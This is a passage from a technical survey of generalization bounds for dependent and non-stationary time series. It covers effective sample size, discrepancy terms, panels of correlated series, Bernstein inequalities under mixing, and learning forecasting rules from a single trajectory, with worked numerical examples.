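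The experiments test the penalty, not the formula for n_eff. They cover ten stock indices from 2000 to 2025, with regimes inferred from returns and volatility. Five kinds of model were trained on eight years of data and then predicted the direction of daily moves over the next two years. The rank correlation between the penalty and the size of the actual gap was 0.729 when the penalty used the crisis share that later occurred. When the penalty used only training data, the correlation was 0.084, and its 95% interval included zero.

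The higher figure partly follows from how the two quantities are defined. Both are multiples of the difference between the future and past crisis shares, and the other factor in the penalty hardly varied (0.93 ± 0.02). Its interval, 0.635 to 0.801, is also too narrow, because it was computed as if the 84 test windows were independent. They come from ten markets over about nine periods, and stock markets tend to fall together.

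### A regime missing from the data

If the training data contain no crisis, more calm data cannot help. *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty* proves this with two hypothetical worlds that are identical in calm times. In a crisis, new kinds of cases appear, and their correct answers are opposite in the two worlds. Calm data are the same in both worlds, so every learner does badly in at least one of them, however large n is.

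A calm record only loosely limits how likely a crisis is. After 1,000 steps without one, switching probabilities of up to 0.3% per step remain plausible at 95% confidence. At 0.3%, the chance of a crisis starting within the next 250 steps is 53%. The record gives no information about the model's loss during a crisis.

### The discrepancy term

Effective sample size measures how precisely a record describes the conditions it covers, so bounds for changing series need a separate term for the change. In 2014, Kuznetsov and Mohri, in *Generalization Bounds for Time Series Prediction with Non-Stationary Processes*, combined mixing coefficients with a discrepancy between the training and target distributions. The journal version, Kuznetsov and Mohri's *Generalization Bounds for Non-Stationary Mixing Processes* (2017), also covers losses with no upper limit. In between, in 2015, Kuznetsov and Mohri,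 in *Learning Theory and Algorithms for Forecasting Non-Stationary Time Series*, dropped the mixing assumption and defined a discrepancy that one can partly estimate from data:

disc(q) = sup_f { E[ f(Z_{T+1}) | Z_1, …, Z_T ] − Σ q_t E[ f(Z_t) | Z_1, …, Z_{t−1} ] }

Here Z_t is the example at time t, f(Z_t) is a model's loss on it, and q_t is the weight the analyst gives it. The first term is the expected loss on the next example, given everything so far. The sum is a weighted average of the expected losses at past steps, each given what came before it. The discrepancy is the largest difference between the two across models. It is zero for independent draws from one distribution if the weights add up to 1.

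For a single fixed model with loss between 0 and M, the bound has the form

expected next loss ≤ Σ q_t f(Z_t) + disc(q) + M ‖q‖₂ √( 2 ln(1/delta) )

where ‖q‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. A class of models adds a complexity term inside the last square root. With equal weights ‖q‖₂ is 1/√T, so the bound uses the full record length without any blocks. This works because the differences between each loss and its expected value given the past are uncorrelated, even in a dependent series. With unequal weights, 1/‖q‖₂² takes the place of T. Survey statisticians use the same quantity as the effective size of a weighted sample.

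In the regime example, suppose the series is now in the state where the classifier is wrong half the time. With equal weights on all past steps, the discrepancy is about 0.497 − 0.35 = 0.147, however long the record is. Giving weight only to steps that follow this state removes the discrepancy and leaves about 5,000 effective observations, for which the last term is 0.035. Kuznetsov and Mohri (2018), in *Theory and Algorithms for Forecasting Time Series*, use such weights for a Markov chain and note that they give the largest effective sample of any weights with no discrepancy. The method requires an observable state and constant switching probabilities. Because the weights depend on the data, a rigorous version needs a somewhat larger allowance. If the current state has never occurred before in the record, there are no past steps to give weight to.

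### When the discrepancy can be estimated

The next example has not been observed yet, so estimating the discrepancy requires an assumption about how fast the series changes. Kuznetsov and Mohri split the discrepancy into two parts. The first compares the weighted sample with the last s observations, and the analyst can estimate it from the data. The second compares the last s observations with the next one, and the analyst has to assume that it is small. This second part is at most (s + 1)/2 × M × γ, where γ is the largest change in the conditional distribution from one step to the next, measured by total variation distance.

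A larger s reduces the estimation error but increases the assumed part. With 3,000 equally weighted observations and s = 20, the estimate for a single model can be too low by 0.55M at 95% confidence. With s = 500 the error falls to 0.10M, but the assumed part then stays below 0.10M only if γ is below 0.0004. A series that switches regimes fails this condition, because its conditional distribution changes almost completely in one step. The method suits gradual drift, or a switch that happened some time ago.

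Drift also sets a limit that more data cannot remove. Kuznetsov and Mohri cite a lower bound by Barve and Long for classifying independent examples whose distribution drifts. Ignoring constants, the bound is the cube root of the product of the VC dimension and γ, which is 0.1 for a VC dimension of 10 and a γ of 0.0001.

In their 2018 experiments, Kuznetsov and Mohri chose the weights and the forecasting model together, and compared the result with ARIMA, an ARMA model that can take differences of the series. They simulated AR(1) series of 3,000 values. The table gives the mean squared errors multiplied by 1,000. On that scale, the noise alone contributes 2.5.

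| AR(1) coefficient | Weights from true discrepancies | Weights from estimated discrepancies | ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips from 0.9 to −0.9 and back | 3.14 | 3.74 | 5.72 |
| Drifts from 1 to −1 | 2.80 | 3.53 | 4.35 |
| Jumps at random between −0.5 and 0.9 | 3.28 | 3.89 | 4.07 |
| Constant at −0.5 | 2.57 | 2.89 | 2.59 |

Estimating the discrepancies helped least where the coefficient jumped at random, about every 180 steps, and the method did worse than ARIMA when nothing changed. On eight real series, including exchange rates and commodity prices, the method was significantly better than ARIMA on five and not significantly different on the other three.

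### Many series at one moment

Researchers often try to make up for a short history by adding more series. Suppose n series each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation r. The variance of their average at one moment contains n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, so

Var(mean) = (σ²/n) × [ 1 + (n − 1) r ]

n_eff = n / [ 1 + (n − 1) r ]

A widely used electricity benchmark has 321 series, one per customer. If their correlation is 0.2, n_eff is 321/65 = 4.9. It can never exceed 1/r, which is 5 here, so doubling the number of series raises it only from 4.94 to 4.97.

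If every series is also an AR(1) process with rho = 0.8, and the correlation between series decays with lag at the same rate, the reductions in effective sample size from correlation over time and across series multiply. A panel of 321 series over 18,000 hours has 5.8 million values, but its effective sample size for estimating the overall mean is 2,000 effective hours × 4.9 effective series, or about 9,900.

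The panel's effective sample size is much smaller if the series share a slow component. Suppose 20% of each series' variance comes from a common factor with a tau of 99, such as a regime that affects every series, and the rest comes from the series' own AR(1) process. The effective sample size is then 667 for one series and 908 for all 321 together.

A shared forecasting rule is easier to learn than a shared mean. If all 321 series follow an AR(1) process with the same coefficient, and their innovations have a correlation of 0.2 across series, the error in the estimated coefficient is proportional to the average product of input and innovation. These products have a correlation of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 across series and none over time. The effective sample size is then 23 series at each time step, or about 419,000 observations in total.

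### Counting blocks of time

If a bound allows any dependence between series, the number of series cannot add to its sample size. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2026) analyse a two-stage forecaster in *HopFormer*. The first stage predicts each series from known information such as promotions, and the second adapts a pretrained neural network to forecast what remains. The paper treats the whole panel at each time step as a single observation, assumes that the sequence of these observations is stationary and beta-mixing, and cuts it into blocks. The sample size is the number of blocks, because all the series in a block could be copies of one another.

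One of their data sets, Favorita-198, contains daily sales for 33 product families in each of six stores. Its 198 series over 1,688 days give about 334,000 values. With a context of 64 days and a horizon of 16, the shortest block is 80 days long. The whole record would hold 21 such blocks if there were no gaps between them and no days were set aside for the first stage.

The error term for the second stage is B√(I/(2m)), where B is the largest possible loss, m is the number of blocks, and I is the mutual information between the trained parameters and the training data. I cannot exceed the storage size of those parameters. The network adapts through low-rank updates, which have far fewer parameters than the full network, but a rank-8 update to a single 512 × 512 matrix still has 8,192. At 32 bits each, this limit on I gives an error term below B only with more than 90,000 blocks, or about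 20,000 years of daily data. The true mutual information may be much smaller, which would make the bound tighter.

The theorem covers a version of the forecaster that trains its stages on separate periods, but the experiments used one that reuses the same data. To estimate the uncertainty of their test results, Zhang and colleagues resample blocks of time and keep all the series together, which accounts for the correlation between series in the same way as the bound.

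### What a model can learn from many series

In *Foundations of Sequence-to-Sequence Modeling for Time Series*, Kuznetsov and Mariet (2018) base the effective sample size on the number of series. They sort m series into k groups so that the series within each group are nearly independent, given the past of the whole panel, and the effective sample size is m/k. This works well if the correlations fade with distance. In their example of households in a hierarchy of neighbourhoods and cities, √m groups are enough, so 1,024 households give an effective sample size of 32. But the example assumes that even the closest neighbours have a noise correlation of only 1/1,024.

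Grouping the series gives no benefit when all pairs are equally correlated. If the innovations of every pair have a correlation of 0.2, any two series are about 0.06 from independence in total variation distance. The bound adds this amount to its failure probability for almost every series in a group. Since 95% confidence allows a total of only 0.05, a group can hold only one series. The effective number of series is then 1 out of 321, compared with 4.9 for estimating their average and 23 for estimating a shared coefficient.

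For neural networks of fixed size, Kuznetsov and Mariet's error term for one model trained on all m series, each of length T, scales as √(kT/m). For separate linear models it scales as √(ln(m)/T). This favours a shared model when there are many more series than time steps, and separate models when the histories are long. The comparison is only a rough guide because the two bounds also contain different discrepancy terms, and either can be large while the other is negligible.

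Many current forecasting models train one network on windows from every series and period. Kuznetsov and Mariet's bound for this case takes the smaller of two error terms, one based on the number of series and the other on the length of the record. The bound never multiplies the number of series by the length of the record, so it doesn't justify counting millions of windows as millions of examples, and neither does the block count of Zhang and colleagues. For forecasting the same series next year, data from another decade usually add more information than another hundred series from the same years, because the new series went through the same shocks. For forecasting new series, the number of separate sources matters. Favorita-198 has six stores, and Zhang and colleagues tested their forecaster only on series it had trained on.

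## Error bounds that use the long-run variance: risk estimates from monitoring data

The number of blocks does not depend on how much a model's losses vary or how quickly they decorrelate. For a single model chosen in advance, a sharper inequality can give a guarantee for a finite record that depends on the long-run variance of the losses, and therefore on the autocorrelation-based n_eff.

### Blocking with Hoeffding and with Bernstein

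Suppose n losses between 0 and 1 split into independent blocks of length k. If we apply Hoeffding's inequality with each block as one observation, as in the blocking proof, the sample size falls from n to n/k.

Bernstein's inequality also uses the variance. In the form that Ziemann and colleagues give, the risk exceeds the average loss, with probability at least 1 − delta, by at most

2 √( v ln(1/delta) / n ) + 4k ln(1/delta) / (3n)

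Here v is the variance of the sum of one block's losses, divided by the block length k. If the blocks are much longer than the correlations last, v is close to the long-run variance, σ² × tau, so the first term is close to its value for n/tau independent losses with variance σ². The block length cancels from the first term, because a block average has variance v/k and there are n/k blocks, but it remains in the second term, which comes from the range.

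For one fixed model whose losses have variance 0.01 and a tau of 9, with n = 18,000, blocks of 78 and delta = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality allows a gap of 0.081 between the estimated and true risk. Bernstein's inequality uses the long-run variance, v = 0.01 × 9 = 0.09, and allows a gap of 0.025, made up of a variance term of 0.008 and a block-length term of 0.017. At this block length, the block-length term stays the larger of the two until n reaches about 90,000.

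The constants matter a great deal in records of this size. An older inequality of Freedman's, quoted in *Self-Normalized Inequalities for Time Series with Sample Variance Only* (Yuan, 2025), gives √(2v ln(1/delta)/n) + k ln(1/delta)/(3n) when applied to the blocks. The figures in the last column of the table do not assume that adjacent blocks are independent. They use every second block as a spacer, as Mohri and Rostamizadeh do, and leave out a coupling term of about 0.002.

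| Inequality | Variance term | Block-length term | Total | Total with spacers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | none | none | 0.081 | 0.127 |
| Bernstein, constants of Ziemann and colleagues | 0.008 | 0.017 | 0.025 | 0.055 |
| Bernstein, Freedman's constants | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.019 |
| Bernstein, estimated variance | 0.006 | 0.038 | 0.044 | 0.099 |

Bernstein's inequality has no advantage over Hoeffding's in the worst case. If the losses had the largest possible variance, 0.25, and each one appeared 78 times in a row, Freedman's version would give a bound of 0.085, slightly larger than Hoeffding's.

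### Estimating the variance from the same losses

An analyst rarely knows v, so the last row of the table uses an inequality by Maurer and Pontil, which Seldin states for independent data. This inequality replaces the true variance with the sample variance, calculated here from the 230 block averages, and uses a larger range term to cover the error in that estimate. The variance term hardly changes, but the range term grows from 0.004 to 0.038.

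Mirzaei, Maurer and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Bernstein Inequality for Dependent Data in Hilbert Spaces and Applications*, build the spacer blocks into the theorem and extend it to vectors of any dimension. This generality makes the bound looser for a single loss. In the example, their bound is 0.03 if v is known and 0.22 if v is estimated from the data, compared with 0.127 for Hoeffding. Their variance term would exceed the block-length term only after about 8 million observations. In their simulation of a series with a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.37, the bound fell almost as fast as 1/n at moderate record lengths. They attribute this to the fast decorrelation of the series, but a record too short for the variance term to dominate would produce the same slope.

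The analyst must still supply the mixing coefficients. Yuan removes them from the allowance, which contains only the sample variance of the blocks, plus terms that shrink faster. The leading term matches Freedman's, with the long-run variance in place of the ordinary one. In simulations with 3,000 to 10,000 losses, the bound held in more than 95% of samples in all four designs. Dependence must still affect the probability that the bound holds. For example, if someone tosses a coin once and copies the result 18,000 times, the block variance is zero, and no formula based on it can detect the error.

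*StreamLTT* (2026) offers a similar choice between two tests for certifying that a decision policy keeps its risk below a limit. The first uses only the range of the losses and is valid for records of any length, while the second adapts to the variance of the losses but relies on a central limit theorem. The first needs no assumption about dependence because it concerns the average of each loss's expected value given the past, which can differ from the long-run risk.

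### An inequality without blocks

Merlevède, Peligrad and Rio (2009), in *Bernstein inequality and moderate deviations under strong mixing conditions*, prove a Bernstein inequality in which the analyst chooses no block length. Let S be the sum of n variables with mean zero, none larger than M in absolute value. If their dependence fades geometrically, then

P( |S| ≥ x ) ≤ exp( −C x² / ( n w + M² + x M (ln n)² ) )

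where w is the variance plus twice the sum of the absolute autocovariances. The factor (ln n)² plays the part of the block length, and for n = 18,000 it is 96. The theorem assumes strong mixing, a weaker condition than beta-mixing, and does not require a stationary series.

If all autocorrelations are positive, w equals the long-run variance. Negative autocorrelations do not reduce w, because its formula takes absolute values. For autocorrelations of (−0.5)^k, w is 3σ², although the long-run variance is σ²/3. The constant C is a larger problem for a forecaster, since it depends on the mixing rate and has no stated value. The inequality shows how the error scales with n, w and M, but a forecaster cannot compute an allowance from it without working out C.

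### Estimating risk when the inputs change

*Reliable Risk Estimation with Kernel Mean Matching under Dependent Sampling* (Zaytsev, Koldasbayeva and Serov, October 2026) used this inequality to put an effective sample size into a risk bound. The bound applies to a trained model whose losses are known at some places or times (the source) but whose risk is needed at others (the target). For example, a network of air-quality monitors may have outcomes at one group of stations and only weather data at another.

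Kernel mean matching gives each source example a weight between 0 and B. It chooses the weights so that the weighted averages of many functions of the inputs, the kernel features, match their plain averages in the target data. The weighted average of the source losses then estimates the target risk, without any target outcomes. For losses between 0 and 1, the estimate differs from the target risk, with probability at least 1 − delta, by at most

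B √( ln(6/delta) / (2n) ) + B √( ln(6/delta) / (2 n_eff) ) + matching error

- The first term covers the part of each loss that the inputs do not explain. It uses the nominal n, because the theorem assumes that these residuals are independent.
- The second term would remain even with perfect weights. The source inputs are dependent, so the record may visit some conditions too often and others too rarely.
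- The third term covers the error in the weights. It grows with the complexity of the loss as a function of the inputs.

The proof uses a third of delta for each term and assumes that no input is more than B times as likely in the target as in the source.

Zaytsev and colleagues include a table of the different quantities they call effective sample sizes:

| Effective sample size | What it governs | Where it comes from |
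|---|---|---|
| n_eff(t) | The average of one function of the inputs, for an error of size t | The inequality of Merlevède and colleagues |
| n_eff | The same average, for moderate errors | The long-run variance |
| Two matching sizes, for source and target | The averages of all kernel features | Block length |
| n_eff(h) | The average of a loss with smoothness h | A formula for the autocorrelations |

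The corresponding effective sample size is n / (ln n + ln(6/delta)). For n = 256 and delta = 0.05 it is about 25, whether the series is nearly independent or strongly persistent, because the strength of the dependence enters only through an unspecified constant.

They use a separate quantity, the effective size of a weighted sample, to measure how unequal the weights are. This quantity also appears in Kuznetsov and Mohri's bound. In a test on Californian housing data with 256 source examples and a severe shift in inputs, it was 26 for the matched weights and 10 for the correct weights. The matched weights nevertheless gave the larger error, 0.126 against 0.101, because capping them at 10 kept them more even but prevented them from correcting the shift.

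### From the inequality to an effective sample size

The second term of the bound comes from rewriting the inequality of Merlevède and colleagues as if it were Hoeffding's:

1. Apply the inequality to an average with error t. For a function with range A, the exponent is K₁ n t² / ( w + A²/n + K₂ A t (ln n)² ), where K₁ and K₂ depend on the mixing rate.
2. Hoeffding's exponent for m independent observations is 2mt²/A². Set the two equal and solve for m, which gives n_eff(t) = K₁ n A² / ( 2 [ w + A²/n + K₂ A t (ln n)² ] ).
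3. Consider only errors t small enough that the last term in the bracket is at most w. Then n_eff = K₁ n A² / ( 4 [ w + A²/n ] ), which no longer depends on t.

This number differs from n/tau. For the losses in the earlier example, w is 0.09 and the formula gives 50,000 × K₁, whereas n/tau is 2,000. Hoeffding's inequality assumes the worst variance that the range allows, so the number is larger when the loss has a low variance. The proof does not justify using 2,000 in the second term.

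The third step requires a long enough record. The stated condition sets the threshold for n/(ln n)⁴ at a multiple of K₂²/K₁, but solving the inequalities in the proof gives a threshold at least four times as high. With n = 256, the longest record in the experiments, n/(ln n)⁴ is only 0.27. Without values for the constants, readers cannot check whether that is enough.

### Smooth losses keep more of the dependence

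To get a usable number, Zaytsev and colleagues model the expected loss as a random smooth function of the inputs, a Gaussian process. Its length scale h is roughly the distance between inputs over which the expected loss changes. If the inputs are Gaussian with d independent components, each with variance s² and autocorrelation r(k), the autocorrelation of the expected loss is on average

[ (1 + a(1 − r(k)))^(−d/2) − (1 + a)^(−d/2) ] / [ 1 − (1 + a)^(−d/2) ], with a = 2s²/h²

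The usual formula, with the weights 1 − k/n, then turns these autocorrelations into n_eff(h).

Suppose a single input follows an AR(1) process with rho = 0.8. If h is 4.5 standard deviations of the input, the expected loss changes slowly, with a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.79 and a tau of 8.7. If h is 0.14 standard deviations, a small change in the input can change the loss completely, so the lag-1 autocorrelation is only 0.13 and tau is 1.8. For 18,000 observations, n_eff is about 2,100 in the first case and 10,100 in the second.

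A rough loss makes the matching error larger, so it is not better overall. The formula also shows that, in this model, the expected loss never has a higher autocorrelation than the inputs, so the n_eff of the inputs is a cautious choice.

### Coverage in simulations and monitoring data

The bound is too loose to use. In simulations with 96 source examples and B = 15, the second term alone was 5.1, although the loss cannot exceed 1. With 96 independent examples it would still be 2.4, and reducing it to 0.1 would require an n_eff of about 54,000. Zaytsev and colleagues therefore use an ordinary 95% interval (1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate) and divide the variance of the weighted losses by n_eff(h) instead of n. The theorem motivates this interval but does not guarantee its coverage.

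They compared it with intervals based on the nominal n, the n_eff of the inputs, and a block bootstrap. The simulations had 300 trials. The real data were fine-particle readings from air-quality monitors in Beijing, ozone readings from US Environmental Protection Agency monitors, and daily maximum temperatures from weather stations. A random forest, trained on separate data, made the predictions. Each of the 250 trials on real data used a run of 128 or 256 consecutive observations as the source sample. The table gives the share of intervals that contained the target risk.

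| Sample size in the interval | Simulation | Fine particles | Ozone | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal n | 85.3% | 90.0% | 74.4% | 50.4% |
| Block bootstrap | 96.7% | 91.6% | 77.2% | 56.8% |
| n_eff of the inputs | 98.7% | 95.2% | 97.6% | 88.4% |
| n_eff(h) of the loss | 97.0% | 94.4% | 88.4% | 71.2% |

For the mean outcome rather than the risk, replacing n with n_eff(h) raised coverage from 84.8% to 92.4% for fine particles, from 58.0% to 96.8% for ozone, and from 77.2% to 90.8% for temperature.

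The simulated results make the method look slightly better than it is, because it learned the smoothness of the loss from 2,500 additional observations. The correction also seems too large in the simulations. For the mean outcome, every corrected interval contained the true value, and the half-width of 0.138 was seven times the average error of the estimate. The uncorrected interval had the better Winkler score, which adds a penalty for misses to the width of the interval (0.134 against 0.276, where lower is better). For the risk, the scores were 0.024 uncorrected and 0.026 corrected. Matching probably already removes much of the error that comes from an unrepresentative run of inputs, and the corrected interval counts that error again.

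The real-data figures are probably optimistic too. Zaytsev and colleagues tried four sample sizes and three values of B, reported the settings with the best coverage and narrowest intervals, and lowered their threshold for adequate coverage to 92%. Runs from the same station can also overlap, so the 250 trials are not independent.

A wider interval cannot correct a biased estimate. In a separate comparison on the same sources, the average error in the estimated risk was larger with matching than with a plain average of the source losses for temperature and fine particles, and smaller only for ozone.

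### The assumption of independent residuals

Kernel mean matching assumes that outcomes have the same distribution given the inputs in the source and the target. The temperature model's inputs are the day's minimum temperature, rainfall and the date, and two stations at different altitudes could easily have different maximum temperatures even when all of these agree.

The most important assumption for the sample size is that the residuals are independent given all the inputs. Ozone can stay high for several days because of stagnant air that temperature and wind speed do not fully capture, and the model's errors would then be correlated. If the residuals had a tau of 5 and the same range as the expected losses, the first term of the bound would need n/5 in place of n. Zaytsev and colleagues acknowledge that real data may violate the assumption and that their practical interval may reflect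 only part of the effect. That interval divides the whole variance of the weighted losses by the n_eff of the expected loss. It is too narrow if the residuals are more persistent than the expected loss, and too wide if they are independent and account for most of the variance.

The assumption fails when a model forecasts a series from its own past. Each sliding window's target is part of the next window's input, so the inputs together contain every target except the last. Given the inputs, the residuals for those targets are fixed, and the weights, which depend on all the inputs, can depend on those residuals. The theorem therefore does not cover autoregressive forecasts, even when their innovations are independent.

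## Learning a forecasting rule from one long trajectory

Most of the bounds so far replace n with a smaller number when the data are dependent. This reduction is often unnecessary when learning a rule that forecasts a series from its own past, as fitting an AR(1) coefficient shows.

### The error of an AR(1) coefficient

Least squares picks the coefficient with the smallest sum of squared one-step errors:

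rho_est = Σ x_t x_{t+1} / Σ x_t²

Substituting x_{t+1} = rho · x_t + e_{t+1} gives the error of the estimate:

rho_est − rho = Σ x_t e_{t+1} / Σ x_t²

Let s² be the variance of the innovations, so that the series has variance s²/(1 − rho²). Each product x_t e_{t+1} has mean zero and variance s⁴/(1 − rho²). Products from different times are uncorrelated, because the later one contains an innovation whose expected value is zero whatever happened before it. The numerator therefore has variance n s⁴/(1 − rho²), as if its terms were independent. In a long record the denominator is close to n s²/(1 − rho²), and dividing the variance by its square gives

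Var(rho_est) ≈ (1 − rho²)/n

The excess risk of the fitted rule is the squared error of the coefficient times the variance of the series. Its average is s²/n, because the factor 1 − rho² cancels. The table assumes 18,000 values and s² = 1.

| rho | n_eff for the mean | Standard error of the coefficient | Average excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18,000 | 0.0075 | 0.000056 |
| 0.8 | 2,000 | 0.0045 | 0.000056 |
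| 0.95 | 460 | 0.0023 | 0.000056 |
| 0.99 | 90 | 0.0011 | 0.000056 |

The standard error would be the same if we took 18,000 pairs of neighbouring values from 18,000 separate copies of the series, so the effective sample size for the coefficient is n. Persistence even makes the coefficient easier to estimate, because the inputs vary more relative to the noise. This doesn't improve the forecast, because a given error in the coefficient causes a larger forecast error when the inputs are large.

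The products form a martingale difference sequence, which means each term has expected value zero given everything before it. The terms can still depend on one another in other ways. Volatility clustering, for example, makes their size predictable and can raise their variance, but leaves them uncorrelated.

Estimating the mean also adds little risk. With rho = 0.8, the mean's n_eff is only n/9, so the estimated mean has variance 25 s²/n. But the one-step forecast is the mean plus rho times the current deviation from it, so only a fifth of the error in the mean reaches the forecast. The added excess risk is 25 × 0.2² × s²/n, which is again s²/n.

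### Why a one-sided guarantee is enough

The same argument works for other rules. Suppose the next value is f*(x) + W, where x is the input, f* is the true rule and the errors W form a martingale difference sequence.

1. Least squares picks a rule f whose training loss is no higher than that of f*.
2. Writing out both losses shows that the average of (f − f*)² over the training inputs is at most twice the average of W × (f − f*).
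3. For any fixed rule, the right-hand side is an average of uncorrelated terms, so it shrinks as fast as it would with independent data. A further allowance covers the choice of f from a class.
4. This limits the distance between f and f* on the training inputs. To limit it on new data, one has to show that the training inputs do not make the distance look much smaller than it is.

The last step only requires that an average of squares not fall far below its expected value. It can fall that far only through a long run of unusually small values, whereas a few extreme stretches can push it far above. Dependence therefore matters less here than in a bound on the generalisation gap.

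Proofs that control both directions still give weaker error bounds when the data are dependent. *Single Trajectory Nonparametric Learning of Nonlinear Dynamics* (Ziemann, Sandberg and Matni, 2022) proves a bound that shrinks at the best possible rate as the record length T grows. For systems that contract by a factor L at each step, however, one term of the bound contains (1 − L)²T in place of T. At L = 0.99, that term is as large as if the record were 10,000 times shorter. *Beyond the Independence Assumption* (2026) studies deep Q-learning, in which a neural network learns to predict the long-term reward of actions, and its error bound still uses an n_eff in place of n.

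### Linear systems that need not mix

The first of the main results concerns linear systems with d variables, X_{t+1} = A X_t + noise. Simchowitz, Mania and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Without Mixing*, assume independent Gaussian noise and a matrix A whose eigenvalues are at most 1 in absolute value. This includes random walks, which never mix. With probability at least 1 − delta, the error of least squares is then at most

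C √( [ d ln(d/delta) + a logarithmic term ] / (T λ) )

where T is the length of the record and C is an unspecified constant. The number λ measures how far the noise of k successive steps moves the system in the direction in which it moves least. Slow mixing increases λ, because the system remembers old noise for longer, and so it reduces the error.

The cost of dependence lies in the choice of k. A larger k gives a larger λ, but the record has to contain enough stretches of k steps, roughly in proportion to d. For a single series with coefficient a, and leaving out constants and the confidence level, the error has three regimes:

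| Coefficient | Error of the estimate |
|---|---|
| Clearly below 1 in absolute value | √( (1 − \|a\|)/T ) |
| Within about 1/T of 1 | 1/T |
| Above 1 | \|a\|^(−T) |

The first row agrees with the AR(1) calculation. For a random walk, 100 times as much data makes the estimate about 100 times as accurate, rather than 10 times. Simchowitz and colleagues call the behaviour of mixing-time bounds "qualitatively incorrect" here, because the bounds get worse as the coefficient approaches 1.

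### Nonlinear rules

Ziemann and Tu (2022), in *Learning with little mixing*, extend the result to much more general classes under squared loss. They assume that the class is bounded and contains the true rule, and that the errors are a martingale difference sequence. They also limit how large the average fourth power of the difference between a rule's predictions and the true rule's can be relative to the average square. This excludes classes in which a rule can be badly wrong on inputs so rare that the record may not contain them.

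Their bound on the excess risk has a leading term that matches the rate for independent data. For d-dimensional linear systems, this term is proportional to d²/T, where d² is the number of coefficients. Dependence appears only in a further term that shrinks exponentially once the record is long enough, so it requires a minimum record length, which they call the burn-in time. The bound allows mixing slower than geometric.

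For linear systems, the proven burn-in grows as 1/(1 − rho)⁴, which is 625 at rho = 0.8 and 100 million at rho = 0.99, before an unspecified constant and logarithmic factors. The AR(1) calculation suggests that a much shorter burn-in is enough. The denominator Σ x_t² has to be close to its expected value, and how close it is depends on n_eff for the variance. At rho = 0.99, this n_eff is about 10 for 1,000 values and 180 for 18,000, so the denominator's relative standard error is 45% for 1,000 values and about 10% for 18,000.

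Rare states also lengthen the burn-in. If the inputs take finitely many values, the condition on fourth powers always holds, with a constant equal to 1 divided by the probability of the rarest value. A crisis state that occurs 1% of the time therefore multiplies this part of the burn-in by 100.

Ziemann and Tu tested the theory on a simulated nonlinear system with 25 variables. They compared a model fitted to one trajectory with a model fitted to independent inputs that had the same distribution at each time. The ratio of the two models' excess risks approached 1 as the trajectory grew longer, but more slowly when the system's largest coefficient was 0.99 than when it was 0.9.

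*Physics-informed learning under mixing* (2025) applies the same approach to regression that uses known physical laws, and the minimum record length again comes from the one-sided condition on the inputs.

### When the class does not contain the true rule

If no model in the class is correct, past inputs can predict the errors of the best one, and the martingale argument fails. Suppose a forecaster uses only constant forecasts for an AR(1) series with rho = 0.8. The best constant is the series mean, and its errors have the same autocorrelation as the series. The excess risk from estimating the mean is 25 s²/n, which is 25 times that of the fitted AR(1) rule.

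The noisy thermometer from the discussion of n_eff estimators, which adds white noise to a slowly varying temperature, is a less extreme case. The best forecast from the latest reading alone is that reading multiplied by the lag-1 autocorrelation, 0.475. Earlier readings would improve this forecast, so its errors are partly predictable. By Bartlett's formula for the variance of a sample autocorrelation, 1,000 readings estimate this coefficient about as precisely as 234 independent pairs would. For estimating the mean, the same readings are equivalent to 50 independent ones.

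Bresler, Nagaraj and colleagues (2020), in *Least Squares Regression with Markovian Data*, proved that such a loss is unavoidable in general. For linear regression with d coefficients and inputs from a Markov chain with mixing time τ_mix, they compare two cases:

- If the noise is independent of the inputs, the best achievable excess risk from noise is of order σ²d/T, where σ² is the noise variance. This is the rate for independent data.
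- If the errors may depend on the inputs, no method can do better than order τ_mix σ²d/T in the worst case.

Their proof constructs two chains that probably produce the same data up to time T but have different best coefficients. The intuition comes from a sticky chain, which keeps its current input for about k steps at a time. With independent noise, the learner gets k fresh measurements at that input, but if the error is a fixed function of the input, it gets the same error k times.

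A correct model does not guarantee the better rate, because the fitting method also matters. Bresler and colleagues show that when the noise is independent, the rate for stochastic gradient descent with a constant step size, which adjusts the coefficients after each observation, can still include the factor τ_mix. For a Gaussian autoregressive chain, they show that experience replay, which reuses stored observations, reduces the factor to √τ_mix. Both results concern simple linear models, whereas neural forecasters usually train on shuffled windows over several passes.

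### Paying only for the dependence that matters

The lower bound concerns the worst chain. For a particular series, the cost depends on how strongly the products of error and input are correlated over time. *Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory*, the 2024 paper by Ziemann and colleagues, turns this into a finite-sample theorem. It covers squared loss, stationary beta-mixing data, and classes that either are convex, as linear models are, or contain the true rule. A condition on higher moments must also hold, and the paper verifies it for linear regression, finite classes and sufficiently smooth functions, among others. For a class with d parameters, the excess risk is at most a constant times

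V (d + ln(1/delta)) / n

Here V is essentially the largest long-run variance of the product of the error and the difference between a rule and the best one, with that difference scaled to have a mean square of 1. If the errors are a martingale difference sequence with constant variance, as in the AR(1) example, V equals that variance. V is 4.28 times the error variance for the thermometer and 9 times for the constant forecast of the AR(1) series. Because the proof uses a version of Bernstein's inequality, the block length affects only the minimum record length.

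The theorem's minimum record length is again its weak point. For bounded linear regression with a correct model, this minimum grows with the square of the block length. For an AR(1) series with rho = 0.8 whose values and innovations never exceed three standard deviations, the minimum at 95% confidence is about 11 million values, even if its unspecified constant is 1. The theorem therefore shows how the error scales, but it gives no numerical guarantee for a record of 18,000 values.

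Neural networks with a fixed architecture usually form a non-convex class. If such a class does not contain the true rule, the theorem does not cover ordinary least squares, although Ziemann and colleagues say a modified estimator would remove this restriction. The restriction also exists for independent data.

### Slow mixing and recurrence

Maurer (2023), in *Generalization for slowly mixing processes*, bounds the risk itself instead of the excess risk, and does not need squared loss. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1, no two observations are more than a distance of 1 apart, and the loss changes by no more than the distance between observations. Then, with probability at least 1 − delta, every model in the class satisfies

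risk ≤ largest training loss + 2G + φ(τ) + e ln(1/delta)/(n − τ)

The analyst chooses the delay τ, measured in steps. G is the average distance from each observation to the nearest one at least τ steps earlier, and φ(τ) is the phi-mixing coefficient. With n = 18,000, δ = 0.05 and a delay of 1,000 steps, the last term is only 0.0005, whereas blocks of 1,000 would leave 18 observations. The mixing coefficient also appears once, instead of once per block.

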